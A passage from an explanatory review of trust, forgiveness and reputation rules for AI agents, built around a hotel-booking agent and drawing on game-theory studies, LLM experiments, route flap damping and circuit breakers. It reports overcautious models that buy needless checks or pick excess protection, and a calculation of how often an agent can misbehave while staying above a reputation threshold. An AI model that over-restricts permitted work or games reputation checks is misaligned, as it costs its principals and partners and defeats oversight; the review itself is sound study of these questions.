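Unnoticed failures are a better reason to give failures extra weight. If the booking agent catches only a third of wrong bills and records the rest as successes, each one it catches stands for about three, and a weight of 3 roughly corrects the estimate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, use this reasoning in a simulated marketplace where language models write the product listings and the platform sees only buyers' complaints. They assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so fewer misled buyers complain. The penalty for a complaint above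 the normal level is therefore about 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with the lowest. The figure depends on how quickly buyers check less as trust grows, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

Penalising failures more heavily can also deter misbehaviour. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) derives the same long-run formula and calculates how often an agent can misbehave while keeping its reputation above a threshold. With the default settings, an agent could misbehave up to a third of the time if failures have no extra weight, and up to a seventh if they have a weight of 3. If the penalty grows with each failure, any constant rate of misbehaviour eventually pushes the agent's reputation below the threshold. Over 300 interactions, an agent could misbehave about 100 times with no extra weight, 43 times with a weight of 3, and 10 times with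 the growing penalty.

Those figures also show a problem with the rules, which treat honest errors the same as deliberate ones. Every real hotel gets some bookings wrong, so under a growing penalty every hotel eventually falls below the threshold.

### What the bias costs

Yang and colleagues show that lowering a seller's reputation in proportion to complaints hurts honest sellers. A seller who never lies ends up with a reputation of about 1 − cf/r, where c is the severity of the penalty, f is the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and r is the rate at which reputation recovers. With f at 5% and r at 0.1, a severity of 0.4 leaves the honest seller at 0.8, and doubling the severity leaves it at 0.6. They propose forgiving slightly more complaints than an honest seller would attract and penalising only the excess. When they combined this rule with the heavier penalty on trusted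 sellers, buyers and honest sellers in the simulated marketplace did better than under any other policy they compared, for all four language models they tested. A booking agent could similarly tolerate one wrong bill in a hundred before marking a hotel down.

Rejecting good partners also does harm. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested software-writing agents and found that isolating an agent after a single failed check cut the completion rate for harmless tasks from 85.4% to 66.5%. A gradual score that also weighted failures heavily kept the rate at 84.9%. Too much suspicion can even be dangerous. In the survival game in *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), indecision caused almost all the deaths of the one language model that never learned to trust a reliable teammate.

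Counting failures more heavily than successes also makes the score miscalibrated. If a hotel gets 90% of bookings right but scores 0.75, the score understates the chance that the next booking will go well. Suppose that a failed booking costs the firm €100 and a guaranteed alternative costs €20 more than the hotel. The expected cost of failure is €10, so the hotel is the better choice. An agent that reads 0.75 as a probability puts the expected cost at €25 and buys the alternative. Other agents that receive the score as a reputation will make the same mistake unless they know how heavily failures were weighted.

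A fixed weight also keeps the estimate too low however much evidence accumulates. It rates the 90% reliable hotel at about 0.75 after 100 bookings and after 10,000. If the worry is uncertainty, a better safeguard is to keep the estimate unweighted and base risky decisions on the low end of its plausible range, which moves closer to the estimate as evidence accumulates. Starting from a uniform prior, an agent that has seen 20 successes and no failures can be 95% sure that the hotel is more than about 87% reliable. After 200 successes, it can be 95% sure of more than 98%. This safeguard doesn't protect against unnoticed failures or a party that changes its behaviour, which need separate remedies.

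### How people react to bad news

Some designers take their failure weights from psychology. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, describe the experiment behind this claim, in which participants read 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was run, and the negative ones lowered their trust more than the positive ones raised it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed research on areas including relationships, learning and everyday events, and found that bad events generally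 had stronger effects than good ones.

Some of this may be sound inference. One positive statement about the nuclear plant was that it kept good records. Most readers presumably expected that already, so they had little reason to change their minds. But *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* reports that bad events still have more power than good ones in studies that control for how informative they are.

The pattern also has limits. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that both people's existing trust and whether the news was good or bad mattered. Eiser and White add that people tend to discount news that conflicts with their attitudes, and identify one type of expert error that increases trust.

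These findings do not show how an agent should update. The surveys measured how far people's stated trust moved, not whether it became more accurate, so they cannot distinguish overreaction to bad news from underreaction to good news. People may also have been thinking about the consequences of a nuclear accident when they answered. If so, an agent that copied their ratio into its score and then applied a stakes threshold would count those consequences twice.

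Pant and Yu nevertheless set trust to fall about three times as fast as it rises, citing such findings. They report a median ratio of 3.0 across 78,125 parameter settings, but their typical rates, 0.30 for falling and 0.10 for rising, already have that ratio. Their model also passed 49 of 60 checks against the history of the Renault–Nissan alliance, but these checks concern how the two carmakers behaved and don't show whether they judged each other correctly. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) later used the same ratio in a set of environments for training AI agents.

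A ratio measured in one way may not work as a weight in another. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gave each failure 1.5 times the effect of a success, in line with a benchmark from a meta-analysis. Yet total losses of trust were only 0.13 times total gains when the robot was 90% reliable, and 0.53 times when it was 30% reliable. The low ratio at 90% is explained by the scarcity of failures, but at 30% failures outnumbered successes, so something else in the simulation must also have favoured gains.

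People also don't always react more strongly to failures than to successes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, based on the confidence it reported. The AI was right half the time, but it was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others. Li and Steyvers then fitted a learning model to the judgments to estimate how strongly each outcome moved people's baseline trust. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.46 after an error and 0.29 after a correct answer. With the underconfident AI, where a correct answer was the more informative outcome, the rate was 0.14 after an error and 0.51 after a correct answer.

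## How do current AI agents react when a partner fails and then recovers?

Most agents built on language models decide how to treat a partner by reading whatever record of past dealings their designer supplies, without a formula for trust. Researchers can therefore only learn how these agents treat a failing partner by testing them. They have mostly used simple games, in which they can script the partner's failures and count the model's responses.

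### From GPT-4 to newer models

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. After the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Mutual cooperation was worth 8 points a round and a successful betrayal 10, and the program never retaliated, so GPT-4 scored 90 points by defecting, where forgiving at once would have scored 72. Its behavior therefore looks like a grudge but was also the higher-scoring choice. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in every round. It started cooperating again when they told it that the other player might make mistakes.

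GPT-4 is a poor guide to later models, which differ widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive versions, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. A firm that upgrades its booking agent may therefore get one that cooperates with hotels much more or much less than the old one did.

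Even Claude Opus 4.6 rarely forgave at once, cooperating in only about 4.5% of rounds after the other player defected, compared with 92.8% after the other player cooperated. Apologies may change this. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found that wronged agents cooperated after an apology at rates from about 21% (Mistral Large 3) to 76% (Claude Opus 4.8).

### Paying to check a teammate

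An agent may defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it distrusts its partner or just to get extra points. Chen avoided this ambiguity by using a game in which the players win together and measuring trust by how much an agent gives up to check its teammates.

Four agents must escape a room by entering a four-part password. Each has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three puzzles, an agent sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round it can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer to enter a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. An agent that escapes scores its remaining coins.

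Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that made its answer right or wrong in chosen games. The others could only infer that D was wrong, either when an agent that checked D's puzzle reached a different answer or when a volunteer died.

Some models check strangers far more than others do, so Chen compared each model with a copy of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The ordinary version carried a running summary from game to game. If it checked less than the copy did after D had been reliable, Chen counted the difference as trust.

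| Model | Checks per game, memoryless | Checks per game, D always reliable | Checks per game, D failed in game 1 | Share of checks aimed at D, memoryless | Share aimed at D, D failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
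| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always reliable, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini, which checked little to begin with, cut its checking by about 40%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as much as before.

Chen then ran series of 11 games in which D failed once, twice or three times. The models reacted very differently when D failed only in the first game and then behaved well for ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much over those ten games as its memoryless copy, so D's later good conduct earned it no reduction in checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it had with a D that never failed, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 fell in between. Sonnet did react when D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, and its checking then rose to 2.87 per game.

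The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, while the two Claude models kept checking the whole team, including teammates that had never made a mistake. This may be reasonable, because a volunteer's death shows only that some part of the password was wrong, not which part. After two failures in a row, both Claude models also aimed more than half of their checks at D, so they may need more evidence before they single out a teammate.

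### Two failures together or apart

The spacing of the failures also mattered. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the figure was 24%, about the same as after a single failure. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%.

An agent that only counted successes and failures would not behave this way, because from game 6 on both records contain the same number of each. The Beta formula therefore gives both the same trust level, 0.57 before game 6 and 0.75 before game 11. A forgetting factor makes the mismatch worse. With a factor of 0.9, trust before game 6 would be 0.61 after the adjacent failures and 0.56 after the spread ones, because the second of the spread failures is more recent. Chen suggests that the agents compress their history into a story, and that two failures in a row are easier to compress into "D is unreliable"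 than two spread ones.

But an agent can also have a good reason to treat failures that come close together as worse than the same number spread out. Under a hidden Markov model, two wrong bills in a row suggest a lasting fault at the hotel, while two with several correct bills between them look more like slips.

For example, suppose a sound partner fails in 5% of games and a faulty one in 90%. In each game, a sound partner has a 2% chance of developing a fault, and a faulty one has a 20% chance of being fixed. In the long run, one partner in 11 is faulty. If a partner fails in its first two games, the probability that it is faulty is about 95% by Bayes' rule. If three good games separate the two failures, the probability after the second failure is only about 29%.

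This reasoning supports only a brief burst of suspicion. In the same example, two good games after the adjacent failures lower the probability of a fault to about 3%, because a faulty partner would almost certainly have failed again. Yet Opus still aimed about 55% of its checks at D in games 9 to 11, after at least six good games. That would make sense only if the fault were intermittent, like a hotel's rate feed that breaks at the end of every month.

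The clustering result is also less firm than it first appears. The spacing of the failures changed how the Claude models divided their checks among partners but hardly changed how many checks they made. Opus made 2.23 checks per game after the adjacent failures and 2.27 after the spread ones, and Sonnet made 2.13 and 2.11, respectively. When D's two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than after the spread failures. However, that average includes the three games before D first failed.

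The effect of an earlier good record also differed by model. By the last three games, Opus was less suspicious of a D that had failed in games 4 and 5 than of one that had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious of the D that had failed later. Chen treats such differences between models as descriptive because there were only ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the reliable D.

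### What the checking cost

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust a reliable D, had the lowest score in every condition. Across the conditions with failures, it made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and survived 84%. Of Flash's deaths, 99% happened because nobody volunteered and 1% because of wrong passwords.

GPT-5.1 scored highest in every condition, but the ranking of the other models depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins per agent per game with a reliable D and only 1.92 after two failures in a row. Sonnet's earnings fell less, from 3.08 to 2.71, so it outperformed Gemini only when D failed repeatedly.

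These harms result partly from the rules of the game. An agent dies whenever nobody volunteers, so hesitation is dangerous, and every model died more often from indecision than from a wrong password. If waiting were safe and a wrong password killed the whole team, heavy checking might well be the better strategy. Flash is also one of the smaller models tested, and comparing six models isn't enough to separate the effect of its suspicion from that of general weakness. The puzzles used only one- and two-digit arithmetic. D also followed its script whatever the others did, whereas a real hotel could respond to extra scrutiny by improving, taking offence, or cheating only where nobody looks.

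### Longer memories

Most of Chen's models trusted a good partner more when they had memory. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models and found that a long memory often reduces trust in games where a partner can gain by defecting. Copies of the same model played one another in four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The study varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

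Agents usually cooperated little when they saw no history and much more when they saw one or two rounds. The effect of showing them more rounds depended heavily on the model and the game. As the visible history grew to 80 rounds, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B had one of the steepest declines. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two rounds, 36.2% with five, and 20.6% with 80. Five of the other six models cooperated almost all the time in that game as long as they saw at least one round.

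In Liu and colleagues' explanation, as with tit-for-tat, one accidental defection provokes retaliation. Both acts then stay in view for dozens of rounds, where they seem to justify more defection. To test whether the length of the record was to blame, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view in one game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the record mattered rather than its length. This does not prove that the models had overreacted to the real record, since any agent that repays good treatment will cooperate more when it sees more of it. The better evidence is that the agents reduced their own earnings. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, earned about 40% less in one game when it saw 80 rounds than when it saw two.

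Written reasoning often made the problem worse. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B, given 80 rounds of history, cooperated every time when it answered directly but only 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first. In the models' written reasoning, defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with long histories as with short ones, but words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer. With longer histories, the agents seem to have given less weight to the gains from cooperating, rather than more weight to the risk of betrayal.

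Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits from one game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which was not in the training data, and rose even more in the other games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. That works well against copies of itself, but a booking agent trained this way might keep paying a hotel that overcharged it every month.

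### From an accurate judgment to a good decision

An agent can judge its partners correctly and still act badly on that judgment. In a study by Sarker and colleagues, for example, negotiators identified the saboteur within a few games but gained little from knowing who it was.

A deal in those games needed four of the five votes, so the saboteur could not block one alone. Every game also had at least seven possible deals that all the honest parties could accept. Yet when agents saw only their trust scores, 47 to 64.5% of games ended without a deal. Many of these failed by one vote because one honest agent, holding out for better terms, voted no along with the saboteur. This happened in about 90% of the failed games with Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 48% with Grok 4.1 Fast.

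The agent that held out had usually identified the saboteur. But it realised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome, because the saboteur was going to vote no anyway. Instructions on using the scores helped Grok partly by getting agents to design proposals that could pass without the saboteur's vote. The share of such proposals rose from 19–37% with scores alone to 41–52% with instructions.

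The scores were also better at ranking the parties than at measuring how trustworthy each one was. When the Beta formula produced the scores, the honest parties ended up at 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur at 0.42 to 0.51, about where a stranger starts. The agents had reported plenty of good behaviour by the others but little bad behaviour by the saboteur. When Grok chose its own criteria and had no instructions, it gave the saboteur 0.62, which would be enough to get permissions from a system that granted them to anyone above 0.5.

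Tests of newer models show a similar gap between noticing evidence and acting well on it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 324 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. The scenarios stated the odds and costs, so the best choice at each of three stages could be calculated. Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 81.5% for Gemini, 74.7% for Luna and 62.3% for Sonnet.

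In all 36 pairs of test histories, Gemini and Sonnet changed their behaviour when the evidence called for it and kept it the same when it didn't. They still sometimes chose more protection than they needed. In one case, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after a success and switch to one with performance incentives after a failure. Both models were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they were too cautious each time, choosing the incentive contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure.

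Several models also bought checks they did not need. A check is worth buying only if its result could change the agent's next decision and the expected saving exceeds the price. If the booking agent will pay on departure whatever the hotel's credit report shows, it gains nothing by buying the report. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to check, Sonnet checked in 29 and Gemini in 26. In one of them, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol bought it.

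The same models could miss lower-cost ways to learn. In one scenario, an agent could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower initial cost (1.837 against 1.860), but it showed only that at least one route had worked, not whose advice was good. Following one adviser revealed more and cut the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios of this kind, Sol chose the more informative option every time and Sonnet only once. But in seven matching scenarios where Sonnet could buy the information as an explicit audit, it always did. How often an agent checks its partners is therefore a poor measure of whether it trusts them appropriately.

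In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the correct probabilities for the partner's condition at each step. Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. As in the negotiations, more accurate beliefs alone did not reliably lead to better decisions.

### Honest partners also pay for suspicion

Some models are too trusting. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models and found that those trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate, which made them easy to exploit. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 checks that were worth buying. Making every agent more forgiving would make these mistakes worse.

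But suspicion is not a safe default either, because it also harms parties that have done nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues paired agents that remembered 80 rounds with agents that remembered only two. With Llama 4 Scout, in a game where both players gain if each trusts the other, the short-memory agent kept cooperating despite getting little in return, and it cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner.

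An agent can also distrust the wrong party. When Gemini scored its fellow negotiators on five fixed measures of behaviour, only 27 to 30% of its votes on proposals from parties it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals. Most of the others were on proposals from honest agents that were following instructions to bargain hard.

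## How long should distrust last, and what should end it?

Simple rules for retaliation can turn one accidental violation into a lasting feud, even when both parties want to cooperate and recovery should be easiest.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose the booking agent and the hotel both play tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move. In round 2 the hotel means to cooperate but sends an incorrect bill.

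| Round | Booking agent | Hotel | Scores (agent, hotel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 3 | defects, copying the hotel | cooperates, copying the agent | 5, 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |

Each side copies the other's previous move, so the pattern repeats until one of them makes another mistake. If the hotel forgets to retaliate in round 4, both sides cooperate from then on, but if the agent defects by accident in that round, both sides defect from then on and score 1 point each per round. When both players make errors equally often, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points per round, however rare the errors are.

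One remedy is to let some defections pass. *Generous tit-for-tat*, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in the early 1990s, always repays cooperation but forgives each defection with a fixed probability. Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (5 here), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). The most an agent can safely forgive is then

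min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Each term prevents one way of exploiting the agent. A hotel that defects once and then behaves gains T − R, or 2 points, but loses R − S, or 3 points, in the next round unless the agent forgives it. It has no net gain on average as long as the agent forgives at most a third of the time. A hotel that always defects scores 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, so it averages more than the 3 points it would get by cooperating only if the agent forgives over half the time. The smaller limit applies, so the highest safe forgiveness rate is 1/3. If two players both forgive at that rate, one mistake leads to an average of two retaliations in total before they cooperate again.

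The other remedy, *contrite tit-for-tat*, relies on the party at fault to end the feud. After its mistake in round 2, the hotel cooperates in round 3 while the agent punishes it, and does not retaliate. Both cooperate again from round 4. This is faster than random forgiveness and gives a cheat nothing extra, but both sides must agree on who was at fault. If the agent misreads a correct bill, it thinks its retaliation is justified, while the hotel thinks the retaliation is unprovoked. The hotel then retaliates too, and the feud continues as it would under ordinary tit-for-tat.

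### What people do when mistakes are common

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the other player's final move, not whether it had been reversed. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the other player gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment.

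The researchers distinguished *leniency*, which means continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, from *forgiveness*, which means returning to cooperation after punishing. When cooperation gave the partner at least 4 points, players were lenient 63 to 67% of the time. In a version without errors, where cooperation gave 8 points, they were lenient 42% of the time. Many players said afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to the computer. Forgiveness was less common. Players returned to cooperation in about a third of the eligible rounds when cooperation gave 5 or 8 points, and in 18% when it gave 4.

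Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies the players were using and simulated how each strategy would do against that mixture.

| Strategy | Expected points per game, cooperation gives 8 | Expected points per game, cooperation gives 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 21.0 | 3.7 |
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.0 | 2.4 |
| Stop for good after three rounds in a row with a defection | 29.2 | 1.8 |
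| Punish once after two defections in a row | 29.7 | 1.5 |

The order in the second column of scores is the exact reverse of the order in the first. Patience raised scores when cooperation offered large gains and many players were willing to cooperate, but lowered them when the gains were small and 43% of players used uncooperative strategies. Even in the favourable case, never punishing anyone scored only 28.1.

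The first column also suggests that waiting before punishing mattered more than forgiving afterwards. Ending cooperation for good reduced earnings only slightly if the player first waited for three bad rounds. But the games lasted only about eight rounds, so "for good" usually meant a few rounds, and a permanent break would reduce earnings far more in a long relationship. The best patient strategy could also be exploited. Opening with a defection and then playing the last strategy in the table would have earned 0.2% more, although nobody seems to have tried it.

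Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's online register of replications.

### When the parties may never meet again

All of these strategies assume that the same two parties will meet again, because a threat to defect next time means nothing to a party that won't be there. If the chance of another round is w, the next-round loss in the first limit on generosity has to be multiplied by w, which turns the limit into

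1 − (T − R)/(w(R − S))

With the usual payoffs, the agent can forgive up to 33% of defections if another round is certain, 26% if the chance of another round is 0.9, and 17% if it is 0.8. The limit reaches zero when the chance is two-thirds. At lower chances, a single round of retaliation doesn't deter a defection even if the agent never forgives.

Open networks often fall below that level. *The role of emotions in online social dilemmas* (Vasalou, 2008) gives the example of an eBay buyer who never meets the seller again. A traveller who visits Lisbon once is in the same position. The booking agent can still protect itself by limiting what it pays in advance, or punish a defection by reporting it to others who will deal with the hotel. Refusing to deal with the hotel again no longer punishes anybody, so the refusal should last only as long as it protects the agent or its principal.

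### Programs that forgive

Tit-for-tat treats every defection alike. Several computer scientists have drawn on the psychology of forgiveness to try to make an agent's forgiveness depend on what happened. *Examining Trust, Forgiveness and Regret as Computational Concepts*, by Marsh and Pamela Briggs, adds forgiveness to Marsh's trust formulas, and Marsh describes a later version in *And so, to Calculations*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario. In these formulas, forgiveness may never come, and after a worse betrayal it takes longer to begin and trust recovers more slowly.

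Each agent has a "forgiveness trait", which despite its name measures how unforgiving the agent is. Trust stays low for a period set by this number and then rises by

(other party's regret − own regret + importance of the relationship) / forgiveness trait × earlier trust

For example, suppose the booking agent trusted the hotel at 0.5 before the wrong bill, the agent's forgiveness trait is 0.5, its regret at having trusted the hotel is 0.4, and the relationship's importance is 0.3. If the hotel shows regret of 0.3, trust rises by 0.2 after the wait. If the hotel shows none, the formula gives −0.1, so waiting restores nothing. The agent never forgives if trust has fallen below the limit of forgivability, which is −(1 − forgiveness trait), or −0.5 in this example.

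The same number controls how long the agent waits, how fast trust recovers, and whether it recovers at all, so a designer cannot build an agent that waits a long time but eventually forgives almost anything. The other party's regret both reduces the initial drop in trust and speeds the recovery. If the hotel appears to regret the wrong bill more than the agent does, the formula for the drop turns negative, and the agent ends up trusting the hotel more than before. The model therefore needs a good test of whether an apology is sincere.

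In *Reinventing Forgiveness*, Vasalou and Pitt (2005) model a victim that forgives once it has enough reasons to overturn its negative view of the offence, with no waiting period. The judgment of the offence carries the most weight and depends on the offence's severity, whether it was intended, and how often and how badly the offender has misbehaved before. The model weighs that judgment against apology and repair, a history of helpful dealings, and the victim's empathy with the offender. A sincere apology may be enough after a minor offence but not after a serious one.

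Vasalou and Pitt give the example of a student who hands in his share of a team project two days late. The delay harms the whole team, but his teammates forgive him because he had exams the week before and had always been on time. Vasalou and Pitt argue that punishing someone for an accident can provoke anger or drive a useful member away, though they acknowledge the worry that an offender who goes unpunished may carry on offending.

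The two models also differ in what forgiveness restores. In Marsh's, trust rebuilds from its reduced level. According to Marsh, *In praise of forgiveness* (Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt, 2008) has trust return more or less to its level before the offence once the offender has apologised. In an experiment for her thesis, Vasalou found that a system that showed victims reasons to forgive could restore their trust in the offender, though this leaves open whether the offenders deserved it. For a booking agent, the most useful parts of Vasalou and her colleagues' model are those that help predict future conduct, such as intent and past record, while empathy is of little help in predicting the next bill.

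Language models show a cruder pattern when nobody gives them such a formula. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied agents built on Google's Gemini Pro as they bid for shares of a resource and competed as producers in a market. The researchers used the agents' moves and written reasoning to fit equations for how much weight each agent gave to the others' profits. The weight fell almost to zero as soon as another agent took more than its cooperative share. The equation does not include earlier offences, so the weight recovers a round after the offence stops, apart from a steady decline as the game nears its end. A separate punishment term fades over several rounds, or faster if the offender takes less than its share to make up for the offence. But one of the prompts told the agents to punish exploitation in the next round, so part of this pattern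 may come from the instructions.

### Separate thresholds for suspension and return

Engineers have dealt with a similar problem on the internet since the 1990s. Networks constantly exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. A faulty line can make a route disappear and return repeatedly, which engineers call flapping, and routers far away have to process every change. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998), published as the internet standard RFC 2439, describes a way to suspend such routes.

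The router keeps a penalty score for each route. The score rises each time the route disappears and halves after each fixed period, called its half-life. The router stops using the route when the score goes above one threshold and resumes when it falls below a lower one. The suspension has a maximum length, however bad the route's history.

Routers from Cisco, a large manufacturer, by default add 1,000 points to a route's score each time it disappears, suspend the route when the score exceeds 2,000, and restore it when the score falls below 750. The score halves every 15 minutes. Three disappearances in quick succession bring it to about 3,000, and it takes about half an hour to fall to 750. Doubling the number of disappearances adds only 15 minutes to the suspension, so six in quick succession lead to 45 minutes and twelve to an hour, which is also the default maximum.

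Setting the return threshold at 750, below the suspension threshold of 2,000, keeps the route out of use longer, but one new fault after it returns does not suspend it again. If the route returned as soon as its score fell back to 2,000, it would be in use again after about nine minutes, and a single new fault would suspend it at once. A booking agent could use the same design with a half-life of months. It would suspend a hotel after several wrong bills close together, but would not suspend it again for one mistake after its return.

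Villamizar and colleagues also suggest suspending a route less readily when it is the only one to its destination. The booking agent can likewise drop an unreliable hotel more easily in central Lisbon than in a village with no other place to stay. They also warn against too short a half-life. If a fault recurs exactly once per half-life, the score just after each fault is at most 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, which never exceeds 2,000. The route can keep failing at that pace forever without being suspended.

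### Why the default settings were too harsh

*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (RFC 7196; Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) reports that many operators had switched route flap damping off because it penalized well-connected networks. When a route changes, the news reaches a distant router along many paths, and each path can produce several messages before the routers settle on a new route. The distant router counted these messages as separate faults, so one brief failure could lead it to suspend a healthy network that had many connections.

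During one week of measurements in 2010, a threshold of 2,000 suspended about 13% of all address blocks. But in another week-long experiment, only 3% of the blocks produced 36% of the messages. The table shows what higher thresholds would have done. The last column uses the 15-minute half-life and the return threshold of 750.

| Suspension threshold | Address blocks suspended | Share of all blocks | Messages remaining, compared with no damping | Shortest suspension |
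|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 53% | 21 minutes |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 81% | 45 minutes |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 89% | 60 minutes |

Pelsser and colleagues recommended a suspension threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. They did not change the half-life or the return threshold. As a result, far fewer routes get suspended, but each suspension lasts longer. They also asked manufacturers not to change the defaults in existing equipment, because that could disrupt networks that relied on them, and allowed for a test mode in which the router calculates penalties without suspending any routes.

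A booking agent can make the same counting error. One overcharge may reach it as a wrong invoice, a complaint from the traveller, an alert from the card company and a corrected invoice. If the agent counts these as four violations, it will suspend a hotel for one mistake, and it will penalize hotels that communicate more most heavily. The agent should group messages about the same incident before counting violations. It could also test a new rule on its old bookings to see which good hotels the rule would have dropped.

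### Testing a party before it returns

A suspended route returns after enough quiet time. A *circuit breaker*, which the software engineer Michael Nygard popularised in his 2007 book *Release It!*, adds a test. It is a small piece of code between a program and a service the program depends on, such as the booking agent's fare tool, and it has three states.

While the breaker is closed, all calls go through and the breaker counts failures. If too many fail, it opens, and the agent's calls then fail immediately or go to a backup tool. This spares the agent long waits and gives an overloaded service time to recover. After a set delay, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. It closes if they succeed, but if they fail, it opens again and the delay starts over. Resilience4j, a widely used Java library, by default opens the breaker when half of the last 100 calls have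 failed, waits 60 seconds, and then allows ten trial calls.

The half-open state is a short probation and, like any probation, it can miss a fault. If a tool now fails on one call in ten, it has a 35% chance of passing ten trials without an error (0.9 to the power of 10). The agent would need 29 trials to bring that chance below 5%. A fare tool that answers hundreds of queries a day could complete them within a day, but a hotel that the firm books twice a year would take over 14 years.

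The trials also have to resemble the task that failed. A standard circuit breaker detects a call that returns an error or takes too long, but not a fare that is €50 too low. If the tool gave a wrong price, the agent has to compare the trial fares with those on the airline's own website.

### Browsers and certificate authorities

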